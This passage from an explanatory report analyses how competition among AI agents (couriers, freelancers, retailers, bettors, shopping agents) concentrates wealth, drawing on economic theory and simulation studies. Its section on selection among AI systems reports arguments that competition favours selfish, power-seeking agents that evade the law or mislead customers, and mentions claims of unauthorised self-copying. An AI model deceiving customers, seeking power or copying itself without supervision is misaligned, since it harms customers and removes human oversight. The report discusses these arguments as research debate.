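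Agents also have to learn the probabilities, and Easley and colleagues compared two ways of doing so. A Bayesian agent starts with a list of possible models of demand and shifts its belief toward those that fit the data. A no-regret agent needs no list, and adjusts its bets so that its average growth catches up with that of the best fixed rule in hindsight. If the true model is on the Bayesian agent's list, the no-regret agent ends up with a negligible share, even though its total shortfall grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. But if the list omits the true model, or if the Bayesian agent makes tiny random errors when it updates, the Bayesian agent's share vanishes instead. A single change in demand can also end the Bayesian agent's advantage, so a courier agent that dominated a city with stable demand could lose its lead after a new motorway opened.

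Their analysis treats agents as price takers, so each ignores its own effect on prices. This seems reasonable for one agent among a hundred, but much less reasonable for one with 99% of the pool. *The Reality Game* (2009) studies pools in which the bets can influence the outcome. In every case it examined, one player ended up with nearly all the wealth, and the richer that player became, the less likely any other player was to overtake it.

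### Contests for jobs

Couriers spend money to win work as well as to forecast it. Gordon Tullock's model of contests, published in 1980, describes the effect of a larger budget. An agent's share of the jobs, or its chance of winning a single job, is its spending raised to a power *r*, divided by the sum over all agents:

share of agent *i* = *x*ᵢ^*r* / Σⱼ *x*ⱼ^*r*.

The exponent *r* sets how strongly the contest rewards outspending rivals. At *r* = 1, the share is proportional to spending, as in a lottery where each dollar buys a ticket. The table shows what an agent gets if it has twice the budget of each rival and all agents spend everything. In the last column, two agents use their winnings from each contest as their budgets for the next.

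| *r* | Share against one rival | Share against 99 rivals | Share against one rival, third contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 1.4% | 52% |
| 1 | 67% | 2.0% | 67% |
| 2 | 80% | 3.9% | 99.6% |
| 4 | 94% | 14% | almost 100% |

An agent with twice each rival's budget wins only a small share of a crowded market at first, even when *r* is 4. Reinvestment matters much more, because each contest raises the ratio between two agents' budgets to the power *r*. At *r* = 2, a ratio of 2 becomes 4, then 16, then 256. Even at *r* = 1.1, an agent that starts with twice the other's budget holds about 99% of their combined budget after twenty contests.

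*Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) calls contests with an exponent *r* above 1 "rich-rewarding" and those below 1 "poor-rewarding". In a poor-rewarding contest, the richer agent still wins more often, but the poorer agent gains on average if the winner takes both agents' resources. For example, at *r* = 0.5, an agent with one third of the total has a 41% chance of winning all of it. At *r* = 1, neither agent gains on average. *Proportional resource allocation in dynamic n-player Blotto games* (2020) finds an equilibrium for a series of such contests in which all players spend the same fraction of their remaining budgets in each contest, so the ratio between their budgets stays constant.

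Competing on speed tends to produce a very high exponent. If a job board gives each job to the first acceptable bid, an agent that is consistently a millisecond faster than another wins every job they both want. Random network delays lower the exponent, and so does collecting bids for a minute before choosing among them.

An advantage can have less effect when each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. In *Two-Stage Asymmetric Tullock Contests with Cost Shifters and Endogenous Continuation Decision* (2025), the odds of winning between two players depend on the square root of their relative advantage in prize and cost. A courier that can put in the same effort at a quarter of its rival's cost has odds of 2 to 1 rather than 4 to 1.

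The operator of a market can also change the contest. Fan, Kuang and Lu (2026), in *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players*, study which prize rules draw the most total effort from two unequal players who compete on several things at once. For couriers, these might be price, speed and reliability. If the prize can depend only on how many of these comparisons each player wins, the best rule splits it unless one player wins by a sufficient margin. If the rule can also depend on who the players are, the best one may give the weaker player a head start. A job board that wanted its couriers to try hard might therefore spread the work for purely commercial reasons.

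### Why software differs from human labour

An excellent human dispatcher can manage perhaps fifty deliveries a day. Once that person is fully booked, customers go to the second best, then the third, so a slightly worse dispatcher still makes a living. Training another dispatcher as good as the first takes years and may fail. Software removes much of this limit. An owner can run many copies of a good agent, each copy may serve several customers at once, and the profits can pay for more copies next month.

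In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), the economist Sherwin Rosen explained how small differences in people's talent become very large differences in income. This happens when customers do not see several mediocre performances as a substitute for one excellent one, and when the cost of a performance rises little with the size of the audience, as with a record or a broadcast. The best performers can then serve most of the market.

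Agents often meet the second condition, but the first depends on the task. Suppose agent A delivers 98% of parcels on time and agent B 97%, and a late parcel costs the customer $20. A's extra reliability is worth 20 cents per parcel. If A can serve everybody, all well-informed customers will choose A when it charges 15 cents more than B, but they will all choose B when A charges 25 cents more. A's share can therefore reach 100% while it has very little ability to raise prices, as long as B remains ready to return.

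Copying an agent increases its owner's share when only the owner can copy it. But if the model's developer sells the agent to anyone, a hundred couriers can all have the best one within a day, and it no longer gives any of them an advantage over the others. Money may then concentrate with the developer instead.

### Selection among AI systems

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection: they vary, their features persist from one version to the next, and some versions spread more than others. Many generations of software could pass within minutes. Competition pushes firms to hand over more decisions and to copy whichever designs work best. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "don't break the law", so it will generally earn more. Hendrycks concludes that the most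 influential agents will tend to be selfish and power-seeking, even if nobody set out to build them that way.

If this is right, a market could start with agents that don't seek power and end with agents that do. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that people are breeding AI systems much as they bred dogs, and can select for obedience. They add that firms constantly borrow ideas from competitors, which mixes the lines of descent and weakens natural selection. Competition can also favour safety. Airlines became safer while competing for passengers, because passengers cared about safety and regulators enforced it. Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks's conclusion only for AI systems that "go feral", meaning they copy themselves without human supervision and compete for money and computing time.

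Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that breeders can test only how a complex system behaves, so they may miss rare catastrophic failures, and that AI systems have already copied themselves without authorisation. Boudry responded in *What Does AI Want?* (2026) that a deployed language model has nothing at stake when it appears to deceive someone, because its spread does not depend on whether the deception works. Rana and Singh, in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026), want regulators to measure when a system passes from a breeder's control into an open ecosystem.

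Boudry's point is weaker in a market where earnings pay for copies. A courier agent that profits by misleading customers will get more copies, because its owner sees the profit and may not see the cause. The owner is still breeding the agents, but for profit rather than obedience. Faithful agents can also produce concentration, however.

### Forces that hold concentration back

**Capacity limits** put a ceiling on concentration. If no owner can serve more than a fraction *c* of the market, the HHI cannot exceed *c*, because each squared share is at most *c* times the share, and the shares sum to 1. A 10% limit therefore keeps the HHI at or below 0.10. Limits also stop profits from compounding. Kelly imagined a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. At even odds, a gambler who is right 60% of the time makes an average of 20 cents a week, and one who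 is right 53% of the time makes 6 cents. The ratio of their average profits stays at about 3.3 however long they play. A limit on each agent's concurrency, the number of jobs it can do at once, achieves little if the owner can start another copy.

Under **congestion pricing**, a supplier raises its price when customers demand more than it can serve. Suppose agent A earns 50 cents more per job than agent B before paying for compute. Each rents compute from its own supplier, whose price per job rises by one cent with every extra job per hour. A outgrows B until it handles 50 more jobs an hour, at which point its higher compute price cancels its advantage. In a market of 150 jobs an hour, A ends up with 100 and B with 50. If both rent from the same congested supplier, congestion pricing can instead increase concentration, because both pay the higher price and the agent with the thinner margin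 drops out first.

The data that agents buy can have **diminishing returns**. In one of Qian's examples, three unknown facts decide the outcome, and each of three sources reveals a different pair of them. The first source gives two facts, the second adds one, and the third adds nothing. Forecasting also has diminishing returns. In the betting pool, the disadvantage is roughly proportional to the square of the forecasting error, so halving the error removes three quarters of the disadvantage. But the remaining quarter still compounds, producing the same 148-fold gap in 2,000 rounds instead of 500. Diminishing returns reverse concentration only when they weaken the advantage of size itself, as in a contest with *r* below 1.

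**Imitation** erodes the leader's advantage in growth rate. If rivals close 1% of the remaining gap in growth rates each round, an initial edge of 0.01 nats per round adds up to about one nat. The leader ends up with 2.7 times its rival's wealth, or 73% of a two-agent pool, and stays there. If rivals close 5% per round, it ends up with about 55%. Imitation therefore stops the wealth gap from widening but doesn't close it, because equally good agents grow at the same rate from unequal holdings. A leader that keeps finding new advantages before rivals have copied the old ones can still pull away.

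New entrants dilute the leader's share. If newcomers with ordinary forecasts bring in 1% of the pool's money each round, they cancel a 0.01-nat edge and the leader's share shrinks toward zero. If they bring in 0.25%, the leader's share fluctuates around half. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020) models an economy in which people die and new ones enter, so those with the most accurate beliefs die before they can profit from them. Replacing AI agents often might have the same effect, but only if the replacements do not inherit the money and customer lists.

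**Separate niches** let several agents lead at once. One courier may be best at carrying medical samples and another at moving furniture. If ten equal niches each have a single supplier, the HHI is 0.10 for the whole city but 1 within each niche. A hospital with only one possible courier gains little from the lower citywide figure. Niches can also keep the ranking of firms from settling. Blume and Easley's survey describes their 2002 result that when a firm's profitability depends on how capital is spread across the other firms, the market need not settle down, and inefficient firms can even drive out efficient ones.

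The theory gives different predictions for different combinations of these conditions:

- Wealth drifts toward one owner when an edge in growth rates lasts, the owner reinvests the profits, and rivals can neither copy the edge nor avoid competing against it. Contests with *r* above 1 have the same effect when winnings pay for the next contest.
- The spread of wealth becomes stable when rivals copy the edge and no new one follows, when a capacity limit binds each owner, when different agents lead in separate niches, or when newcomers bring in enough money to offset part of the leader's growth.
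- Agents return toward equality when *r* is below 1 and they have similar costs. Where an edge has already made them unequal, removing it is not enough, and equality also requires something that evens out their holdings, such as redistribution or regular budget resets.

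## Simulations in which agents compete for income

The couriers in the theoretical models follow fixed rules when they bet, bid and reinvest. Agents built on language models can also copy a rival, look for a niche or misread their instructions. Several research groups have put such agents into artificial markets, given them no goal beyond earning money for themselves, and recorded how unequal they became.

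### An early result with two restaurants

*CompeteAI* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) simulated a town with two restaurants and 50 customers, all run by a 2023 version of GPT-4. Each day the restaurant agents could change their menus, chefs and advertising. The customers then read both restaurants' scores and comments and chose where to eat.

In 6 of 9 runs in which customers chose alone, one restaurant had more than 80% of the customers from about day 5 through day 15. The restaurant that did better on the first day received more comments, which gave its agent more to learn from and reassured later customers. In other runs, many customers ate as families, couples, or groups of friends or colleagues and chose by majority vote, and one restaurant took over in only 1 of 6. These groups cared less about reputation and more about trying something new. With so few runs, a difference this large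 would appear about one time in twelve even if grouping had no effect.

The study is now mainly of historical interest, because the model it used is more than three years old and a market with only two sellers is highly concentrated from the start. But it showed language-model agents reproducing cumulative advantage. Buyers did not obviously suffer, since the food improved in at least one restaurant in 13 of the 15 runs.

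### A job market with public ratings

In *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026) simulated a larger market called AI-Work, which resembles freelance platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr. In each round, clients post jobs with a budget. An agent can either bid on up to five jobs or spend the round training in one type of task. No one, including the agent itself, can see its true skill, but everyone can see its rating for each type of task.

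The platform gives each bid a score of

*q*^0.6 × *x*^−0.4,

where *q* is the agent's rating from 0 to 1 and *x* is its price as a fraction of the client's budget. It adds a little random noise and assigns each job to a high-scoring bidder that still has room for it. The quality of the finished work then changes the agent's rating.

For example, a new agent starts with a rating of 0.5. If it wins a job and delivers work of quality 0.8, its rating rises to 0.65. On the next job of the same type, it can charge about 48% more than a new rival and still match the rival's score. If they charge the same price, it will usually win, and good work will raise its rating again.

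Money plays no part in this loop, because agents in AI-Work have nothing to buy. They gain an advantage through their ratings, which makes the market more like a Pólya urn than like a courier who buys a second van. The feedback is weaker than in an urn, though, because ratings reflect the quality of recent work rather than the number of past jobs, so they level off. By default, an agent that bids but wins nothing also gets a free training session, after which the platform tests it and updates its rating.

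A good rating helps an agent more when it can do more jobs at once. Chiu and colleagues raised the limit on simultaneous jobs from one to eight and kept the other rules the same. The Gini coefficient rose sharply when there were few types of task, but much less when there were many, because a high rating in one type doesn't help an agent win jobs in another.

In another test, 100 agents acted at random in the market. The Gini coefficient was 0.70 with one type of task, averaged over 20 runs, and 0.24 with 64 types. None of these agents undercut a rival, chose a specialty or tried to build a reputation. The platform's scoring rule and the agents' capacity were enough to turn early luck into a lasting lead.

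The lower Gini also shows that agents shared the work within task types, so variety did more than replace one large monopoly with many small ones. If a single agent had done all the work in each of the 64 task types, at least 36 of the 100 agents would have had no work, and the Gini would have been at least 0.36.

A live platform offers a much weaker hint that variety helps. *Incentive Pathologies in a Live LLM Agent Arena* (Lei and Lei, 2026) reports on 22 agents that earned credits for contributing to chains of reasoning. The top four held 97% of the activity score on 19 October 2026 and 49% six days later. Between those dates, the operator raised the rewards for less common kinds of contribution and stopped steering agents toward the most common one. But the operator also changed the platform's tax rules, and the top ten agents still held more than 92% of the score. The operator is also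 one of the paper's two authors.

### Language models in the same market

Chiu and colleagues then replaced the random agents with eight language models and two simple fixed rules. The "specialist" rule works through a set list of jobs and bids 90% of the budget, while the "greedy" rule bids 80% of it on the best-paid jobs. All ten competed for 100 rounds, with up to three jobs each per round. The table shows averages over ten runs.

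| Agent | Share of income | Average winning bid, % of budget | Rounds spent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.0% | 55% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 14.2% | 74% | 2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 13.0% | 78% | 6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.7% | 87% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% | 73% | 13% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 9.9% | 79% | 6% |
| Kimi K2 | 9.6% | 76% | 12% |
| Specialist rule | 7.1% | 91% | 21% |
| Greedy rule | 5.2% | 80% | 11% |
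| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.7% | 86% | 0% |

The HHI of these average shares is about 0.11, barely above the 0.10 of ten equal agents. The capacity limit partly explains this. Clients posted about thirteen jobs in an average round and each agent could do only three at once, so no agent could take more than about a quarter of them. Averaging also hides some of the inequality, because different models did well in different runs. GPT-5 earned an average of $703 per run, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±$330.

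GPT-OSS-120B took the lead by charging low prices. It won 93% of its bids at little more than half the clients' budgets, so clients benefited from its success, at least on price. Gemini 2.5 Flash trained much more and had a slightly higher average rating, but it earned a smaller share of the income.

An advantage can also come from the prompt alone. In markets of 16 agents, Chiu and colleagues prompted some GPT-5 agents to assess their own skill, study their rivals and plan ahead. These agents each earned 14.3% of the income on average, compared with 9.7% for GPT-5 agents with an ordinary step-by-step reasoning prompt. In a real market, rivals could copy such a prompt within minutes if they obtained it.

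To test larger populations, Chiu and colleagues split each market equally between these two prompts:

| Agents | Types of task | Gini |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 32 | 4 | 0.55 |
| 64 | 4 | 0.66 |
| 128 | 4 | 0.66 |
| 32 | 16 | 0.42 |
| 64 | 16 | 0.57 |

With four types of task, concentration rises with the number of agents up to 64. Part of the rise occurs because the maximum possible Gini coefficient increases with the number of agents, from 0.875 for 8 agents to 0.98 for 64. Dividing each coefficient by its maximum gives 0.57 for both 8 and 32 agents and 0.67 for both 64 and 128, so the only real increase is between 32 and 64 agents. Each figure is an average of only five runs.

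The reason for that increase is unclear. Chiu and colleagues say they added jobs in proportion to the number of agents, but attribute the increase to fewer jobs per agent. If jobs did become scarcer, more agents would have gone without work, and the Gini coefficient would have risen even without feedback from ratings.

The effect of task variety is easier to interpret because the populations being compared are the same size. Going from 4 to 16 types of task lowered the Gini coefficient from 0.66 to 0.57 among 64 agents and from 0.55 to 0.42 among 32. Variety therefore reduced inequality among language models too, though they remained quite unequal.

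Most of this inequality was between agents with the same prompt. With 64 agents and four types of task, agents with the better prompt earned $351 on average and the others $288. If every agent had earned its group's average, the Gini would have been 0.05 instead of 0.66. The difference must come mostly from what happened to agents after they started on equal terms. A Gini of 0.66 is still compatible with a fairly competitive market. If 22 of the 64 agents shared all the work equally and the rest had none, the Gini would be 0.66 but the HHI would be only about 0.05.

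Chiu and colleagues also tested what happens when agents can see the previous round's winning prices. In all ten versions of the market, which had different scoring, rating and training rules, this lowered the winning bids in the last ten rounds, on average from 71% to 61% of the client's budget. The agents used the information to undercut each other, although sellers can also use it for tacit collusion. The agents also trained less in the original runs, but training in the last ten rounds fell in only five of the ten versions. The comparison covers only prices and training, so it does not show whether the cheaper work went to more agents or to fewer.

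AI-Work leaves out some things that would matter in a real market, including the cost of compute. An agent that does eight jobs at once pays nothing extra, so congestion pricing can't slow the leader down. In most runs, the "work" is also just a random number that depends on the agent's hidden skill. The experiments are good evidence that ratings and concurrency can concentrate work, but their Gini values would not apply to Upwork.

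### A supply chain with twenty models

In *Market-Bench*, Zheng, Duan and colleagues (2026) gave agents money that they could use to earn more. Twenty retailers, each run by a different language model, started with $22,500 and competed for six steps. In each step, they bid for 1,000 units of stock from a supplier, and the highest bidders paid what they had bid. They then set their retail prices and wrote a slogan.

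Two hundred simulated buyers arrived in each step. Each buyer saw only 12 of the 20 retailers and was more likely to see those whose slogans matched its tastes. It bought from the cheapest of those 12 that still had stock. An agent went bankrupt if its funds fell below zero.

Over ten runs, the average Gini of the retailers' wealth rose from 0.07 to 0.21 and the top-four share rose from 23% to 33%, while the HHI stayed at about 0.08 to 0.10. The number of active agents fell to about 8 of the 20. These results look inconsistent at first, since a market should be very unequal after 12 of its 20 sellers have dropped out.

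The main explanation is that wealth includes the starting money. The simulation charges no rent, wages or storage costs, so an agent that fails to buy any stock simply keeps its $22,500. It can be inactive for the rest of the run and still have almost as much wealth as the average retailer. The average profits of the 20 models show how much difference this makes:

| Measured on | Gini | HHI | Top-four share |
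|---|---|---|---|
| Starting money plus average profit | 0.14 | 0.06 | 31% |
| Average profit alone | 0.68 | 0.17 | 73% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro made an average profit of $36,589 and Gemini 2.5 Flash made $26,104, while 13 of the 20 models made less than $2,500. The Gini in the first row is lower than the reported 0.21, probably because averaging each model's profit over ten runs smooths out differences within single runs. Wealth in this market is therefore only mildly unequal, even though profit is severely unequal. If the retailers had started with $2,250 instead and somehow made the same profits, their wealth would have looked far more unequal.

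The reported HHI must measure something other than wealth or a quantity held by only 8 agents. A quantity held by only 8 agents would have an HHI of at least 1/8, or 0.125, which is above the reported range. The reported spread in wealth implies an HHI of about 0.06, which is below it. Zheng and colleagues do not specify what the HHI measures or when an agent counts as active. It could measure total sales since the start, which would include agents that sold something early and then stopped.

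Buying stock mattered most for profit. Profit had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the fraction of demand that an agent could fill, but only 0.16 with how well its slogans matched the buyers' tastes. An agent that lost the auction had nothing to sell, however good its prices and slogans, while a winner could use its profit to bid for more stock. At the supplier's minimum prices, an agent's starting money was enough to buy 7.5% of the stock on sale in a step, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's average final wealth was enough to buy about 20%.

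Some of the inequality had little to do with competition. Qwen3 30B-A3B made no profit because it never submitted a valid bid. Such failures may be rarer with current models, since those in the experiment are at least a year old. Model size did not explain the results either. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, made more than five times as much profit as ERNIE 4.5, with 300 billion.

Zheng and colleagues also report that agents kept changing places in the ranking. The average profits of the models in 8th and 18th place differed by only about $2,100, so small amounts of luck could reorder the lower half of the table without changing the top two. The changes in rank therefore don't necessarily mean that the leaders were likely to be overtaken.

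Six steps is also very short for a process that compounds. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026) warns that the wealth distribution can look stable only because the researchers stopped the simulation too early. In its simulated town, extra demand raised the income of firms but not of households, because nothing made wages or prices rise when firms sold out. Switching to a smaller language model raised the final Gini by about 6% and lowered median wealth by 23%, while turning off the agents' memory had little clear effect. A result from one model and a few steps may not hold for another model or a longer run.

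### A betting market with unequal information

In July 2026, Qian tested the theory of market selection in the setting where it should work best. The agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, bet on the result of three fair coin tosses, which has eight possible outcomes. All the bets went into one pool, which paid out as in the parcel-betting example. Qian published the predictions and the pass/fail criteria before running the experiment.

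In the main market, three agents received reports on the same toss. The first always learned the true result, the second got a wrong report 10% of the time, and the third 25% of the time. Each round, the agents saw their reports, their wealth and the previous odds, then placed their bets. After 40 rounds, the best-informed agent held at least 99.9% of the pool in all five runs.

This is roughly what the formula for relative growth predicts. The best-informed agent's information was worth 0.69 nats per round and the second agent's 0.37, a gap of about 0.33. At that rate, the leader's share should pass 99.9% after about 21 rounds. The gap is more than thirty times as wide as the one between the two parcel forecasters. A misinformed agent could also fail faster. If the second agent bet everything on its report each round, it would have a 1.5% chance of lasting 40 rounds without losing everything.

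A second market tested whether agents with the same information stay equally wealthy. Two clones learned the result of the first toss, and a third agent learned the result of the second. Qian predicted that the clones would end with nearly equal wealth in at least four of five runs. Their wealth was nearly equal in two runs and clearly unequal in two more. In the remaining run, no agent had bet on the winning outcome, so the pool paid no one and Qian could not score the result.

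Qian's explanation is that language models answer with some randomness, so two clones with the same information can place different bets. The clones often bet everything on very few outcomes, so when their bets differed, one could lose all its money in a single round. An agent with no money could never return.

The winning and losing clones had the same model, information and starting wealth, and neither had a better strategy. If a hundred couriers all bought the same excellent agent, differences in skill would disappear, but randomness in the agent's answers could still ruin some of the couriers. Using a single model would keep them equal only if its copies made the same choices or bet little enough to recover from a loss.

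The clones could have avoided ruin. An agent that knew the first toss could have spread its money evenly over the four outcomes still possible, so that it always had money on the right one. The unequal outcomes therefore came from reckless betting rather than from the market rules alone. Qian suggests that smaller bets or a minimum wealth would test the prediction about clones more fairly.

Five runs per market are too few to estimate how often clones diverge. They are stronger evidence about the best-informed agent, which won every run by a very large margin. Qian also had to run both markets a second time, because only 36% of the answers in the first attempt contained a usable bet. Many agents had run out of space while reasoning. Qian published the changes to the procedure before the second attempt.

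The design also favours total capture. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is always another's loss. No customers bring in new money, no new agents join, and the agents have no other income. The experiment confirms that language-model agents can behave as the theory predicts under these conditions, but few of these conditions hold in a delivery market.

### Why the outcomes differ

The simulations differ in what winners take into the next round, and in what losers have left:

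| | AI-Work, random agents | Market-Bench | Betting market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 100 rounds | 6 steps | 40 rounds |
| What helps a winner next time | A better rating | More money for stock | More money to bet |
| What limits the winner | Jobs it can do at once | Stock and buyers | Only the size of the pool |
| What a loser still has | A chance to train and bid again | Its unspent money | Nothing, if it bet everything |
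| Result | Gini of 0.24 to 0.70 | Gini of 0.21 | One agent with at least 99.9% |

Inequality in Market-Bench is mild partly because the simulation stops early. Gemini 2.5 Pro ended with about 2.4 times the median retailer's wealth, which corresponds to an advantage of 0.15 nats per step. This is almost half the best-informed agent's advantage over the second agent in Qian's market. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had kept its advantage for 40 steps, it would have had nearly 400 times the median wealth.

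The leaders' growth could not have lasted that long, because the supplier's stock and the buyers' demand were limited and profit margins were already shrinking during the six steps. Agents in Market-Bench eventually run out of profitable uses for their money, whereas an agent in the betting market can stake its whole balance in every round. A longer version of Market-Bench would show whether the leaders stop growing before or after they drive out the others.

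Starting money protected the losing agents in Market-Bench because they could leave it unspent, but in the betting market agents risked it each round, so the winners could take it. If every agent starts with a large reserve, the Gini coefficient will tend to be low even if one agent gets all the new income.

In AI-Work, variety gave the strongest protection, but it helps only if agents spread across the available niches. Random agents did so by chance, but the retailers in Market-Bench quickly adopted similar slogans, even though the buyers included bargain hunters, ethical shoppers, trend followers and people who cared most about quality. In a separate experiment by Qian, 20 copies of Claude Opus 4.8 chose among 16 positions and crowded together in every run. This made sense because the rules gave them a bonus for being near each other and did not reduce the reward for crowded positions.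 The experiment therefore doesn't show whether many copies of one model would find separate niches in a market where crowding reduces rewards.

The agents in these simulations have no separate owners who collect the profits, so the simulations measure concentration among agents rather than among owners. In Market-Bench, the HHI of profits is 0.17 when counted by agent. If each developer owned the retailers that ran on its models, the HHI would be roughly 0.34, and Google would receive about 54% of the profit through three agents.

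## Simulations in which agents choose whom to buy from

If customers delegate too, their shopping agents choose the couriers. The market can then become concentrated simply because most of these agents find the same cheap, reliable courier.

Agents can end up choosing the same seller because they copy one another or because they share the same preferences from the start. An agent copies when, for example, it sees that a courier has many past customers and takes this as a sign of quality. Copying amplifies early luck, so its effect builds up over time and can favour a different seller each time the market runs. Shared preferences favour the same seller in every run, starting on the first day. An experiment can tell the two apart by hiding other buyers' choices, which stops the copying but leaves the shared preferences in place.

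### Copying among people

*Experimental study of inequality and unpredictability in an artificial cultural market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) is the best-known experimental study of copying. In an online market called Music Lab, 14,341 people could download songs they had never heard before. The researchers divided them among separate "worlds" that all offered the same 48 songs. Participants in some worlds saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song, while the rest saw no download counts. The first of two experiments arranged the songs in a random grid, and the second listed them in order of downloads.

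Every world started with the same songs and no downloads, so a song that became a hit in one world and failed in another owed much of its success to chance. Each world was in effect a Pólya urn with songs of unequal quality. When people could influence one another more strongly, the songs' success became more unequal and harder to predict. Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs still rarely did poorly.

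### Copying among language models

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, rebuilt Music Lab with 168,480 agents running on 13 language models. Each agent had an age, a country and favourite genres. It looked at the titles of 48 new AI-generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend.

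All the agents in a world ran on the same model. For each model, one world hid the earlier recommendations, eight showed how many each song had received, and eight showed these counts and listed the most recommended songs first. The mean Gini coefficient of the songs' shares was 0.446 without counts, 0.706 with counts, and 0.794 with counts and ranking. For comparison, the Gini would be about 0.44 if 27 of the 48 songs shared all the recommendations equally, and about 0.79 if only 10 did.

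| Population | Gini without counts | Rise with counts | Rise with counts and ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the original experiment | 0.187 | 0.153 | 0.311 |
| All 13 models | 0.446 | 0.260 | 0.348 |
| Five reasoning models | 0.528 | 0.129 | 0.194 |
| Eight other models | 0.395 | 0.342 | 0.443 |

The agents in the first column could not see each other's choices, so copying cannot explain the results there. The songs' shares were still much more unequal among language models than among people, which suggests that agents running on one model have similar tastes even when they have different ages, countries and favourite genres.

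The other columns show the effect of copying. It was larger among the eight ordinary models than among people, and smaller among the five reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The averages overstate how much ranking the songs added to inequality. The Gini was higher with ranking than with counts alone in only 9 of the 13 models, which could be chance. Ranking had a clearer effect on which songs won. In 12 of the 13 models, it moved the results further from the agents' independent choices.

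In some populations, the first few agents' choices largely determined which songs later agents recommended. With ranking, a song's share of recommendations from the first 30 Gemma 3 4B agents had a correlation of 0.998 with its share from the next 690. Its share in these worlds had a correlation of only 0.118 with its share in the world without counts. For GPT-5, a much more capable model, the two correlations were 0.889 and 0.815, so the songs that led early were mostly ones its agents would have liked anyway.

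This pattern held across the 13 models. Agents built on models that scored higher on a general capability index tended to change their choices less when they could see what was popular. The rank correlation was −0.85 when the list was sorted by popularity and −0.55 when it was not. Hashemi and colleagues expect copying on simple tasks like this one to keep declining as models improve. Several of the 13 models, such as GPT-4o, were already old when the study appeared, so its averages probably overstate how much current agents copy.

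People also corrected their early mistakes more reliably than language models did. Hashemi and colleagues split the choices in each world into an earlier and a later half, and compared both with the choices of participants who saw no counts. In 15 of the 16 human worlds, the later choices were closer to these independent preferences. With counts alone, the average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77. Among language models, the correlation sometimes rose and sometimes fell, and with ranking the average change was close to zero. A lack of correction matters less for a model like GPT-5, which had less to correct. The worlds also stopped after 720 agents, so a slower correction might have come later.

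People also correct false popularity only to a limited extent. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) showed 12,207 people an inverted popularity ranking of songs. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, though Hashemi and colleagues note that songs with high appeal could eventually recover.

The comparison with people is rough. People listened to the songs, sampled as many as they liked and downloaded their favourites, whereas the agents read lyrics, always sampled four and made recommendations. People also strongly preferred songs near the top of a list even when the order was random, and most of the models did not. Some of the human concentration in the ranked worlds therefore came from the songs' positions in the list rather than from copying.

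### Shared preferences

Computer scientists have studied shared preferences mainly as a problem of monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) analysed two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the applicants itself or use an algorithm that makes fewer errors but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked applicant who is still available. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under fairly mild conditions, there is some level of accuracy at which each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, but both would hire better people on average if neither used it.

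The firm that hires second does worse with a shared list than with a separate one. It has to take the next person on the shared list and is exposed to the same mistakes, whereas a separate list would give it a second opinion. When two equally accurate lists disagree about who is best, the top name on either list is on average better than the second name on it.

The same argument applies to two customers who each need a courier. Suppose three couriers are worth $10, $5 and $0 to each customer, and each courier can take only one job. A customer's own ranking puts the best courier first 57% of the time, and a shared shopping agent's ranking does so 60% of the time. Under one standard model of ranking errors (the Mallows model), the two customers together gain $12.41 on average with separate rankings and $12.36 with the shared agent. But a customer who stopped using the agent while the other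 kept it would gain less than if both used it.

The loss is small here. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. But monoculture can have a large effect on market shares when sellers have no capacity limit. If the three couriers could each take any number of jobs, customers with separate rankings would give them about 57%, 29% and 14% of the work (an HHI of 0.43), while customers who all used one ranking would give all of it to one courier (an HHI of 1).

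Training may be one reason agents have similar preferences. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) studies a common training step that moves a model toward the answers people prefer. It reports a correlation of 0.70 among agents running on the same model. In one model family, the training step raised the correlation by 0.24 in a small version and 0.28 in a large one.

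### Fifty shippers and one favourite carrier

*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulates a freight market, where carriers, unlike songs, can be fully booked. The simulation covers 30 days and has 20 carriers and 50 firms with goods to ship. Each firm has one load a day. Its agent, which runs on a GPT, Claude or Gemini model, reads a list of carriers with their prices, customer ratings, daily capacities and specialties, and names its top three. The platform offers the load to these three in turn until one has room.

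On the first day, the agents could not copy one another because they had no information about one another's choices. Even so, in five runs with the standard settings and GPT agents, the most popular carrier received between 14 and 37 of the 50 first choices. The highest figure in any version of the market was 38, or 76%. For a given set of carriers, GPT, Claude and Gemini agents all had the same favourite. In the example Ezaki and colleagues describe, this was the cheapest of the established carriers with high reliability, a sensible choice for any one shipper.

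These figures are shares of requests, not of completed work. The average load weighed 16 tons and the largest carriers could move about 70 tons a day, so a carrier with 38 requests could carry only about four average loads a day. This limit kept completed work spread across carriers from the beginning, but most shippers had to use their second or third choice, and some loads did not move at all.

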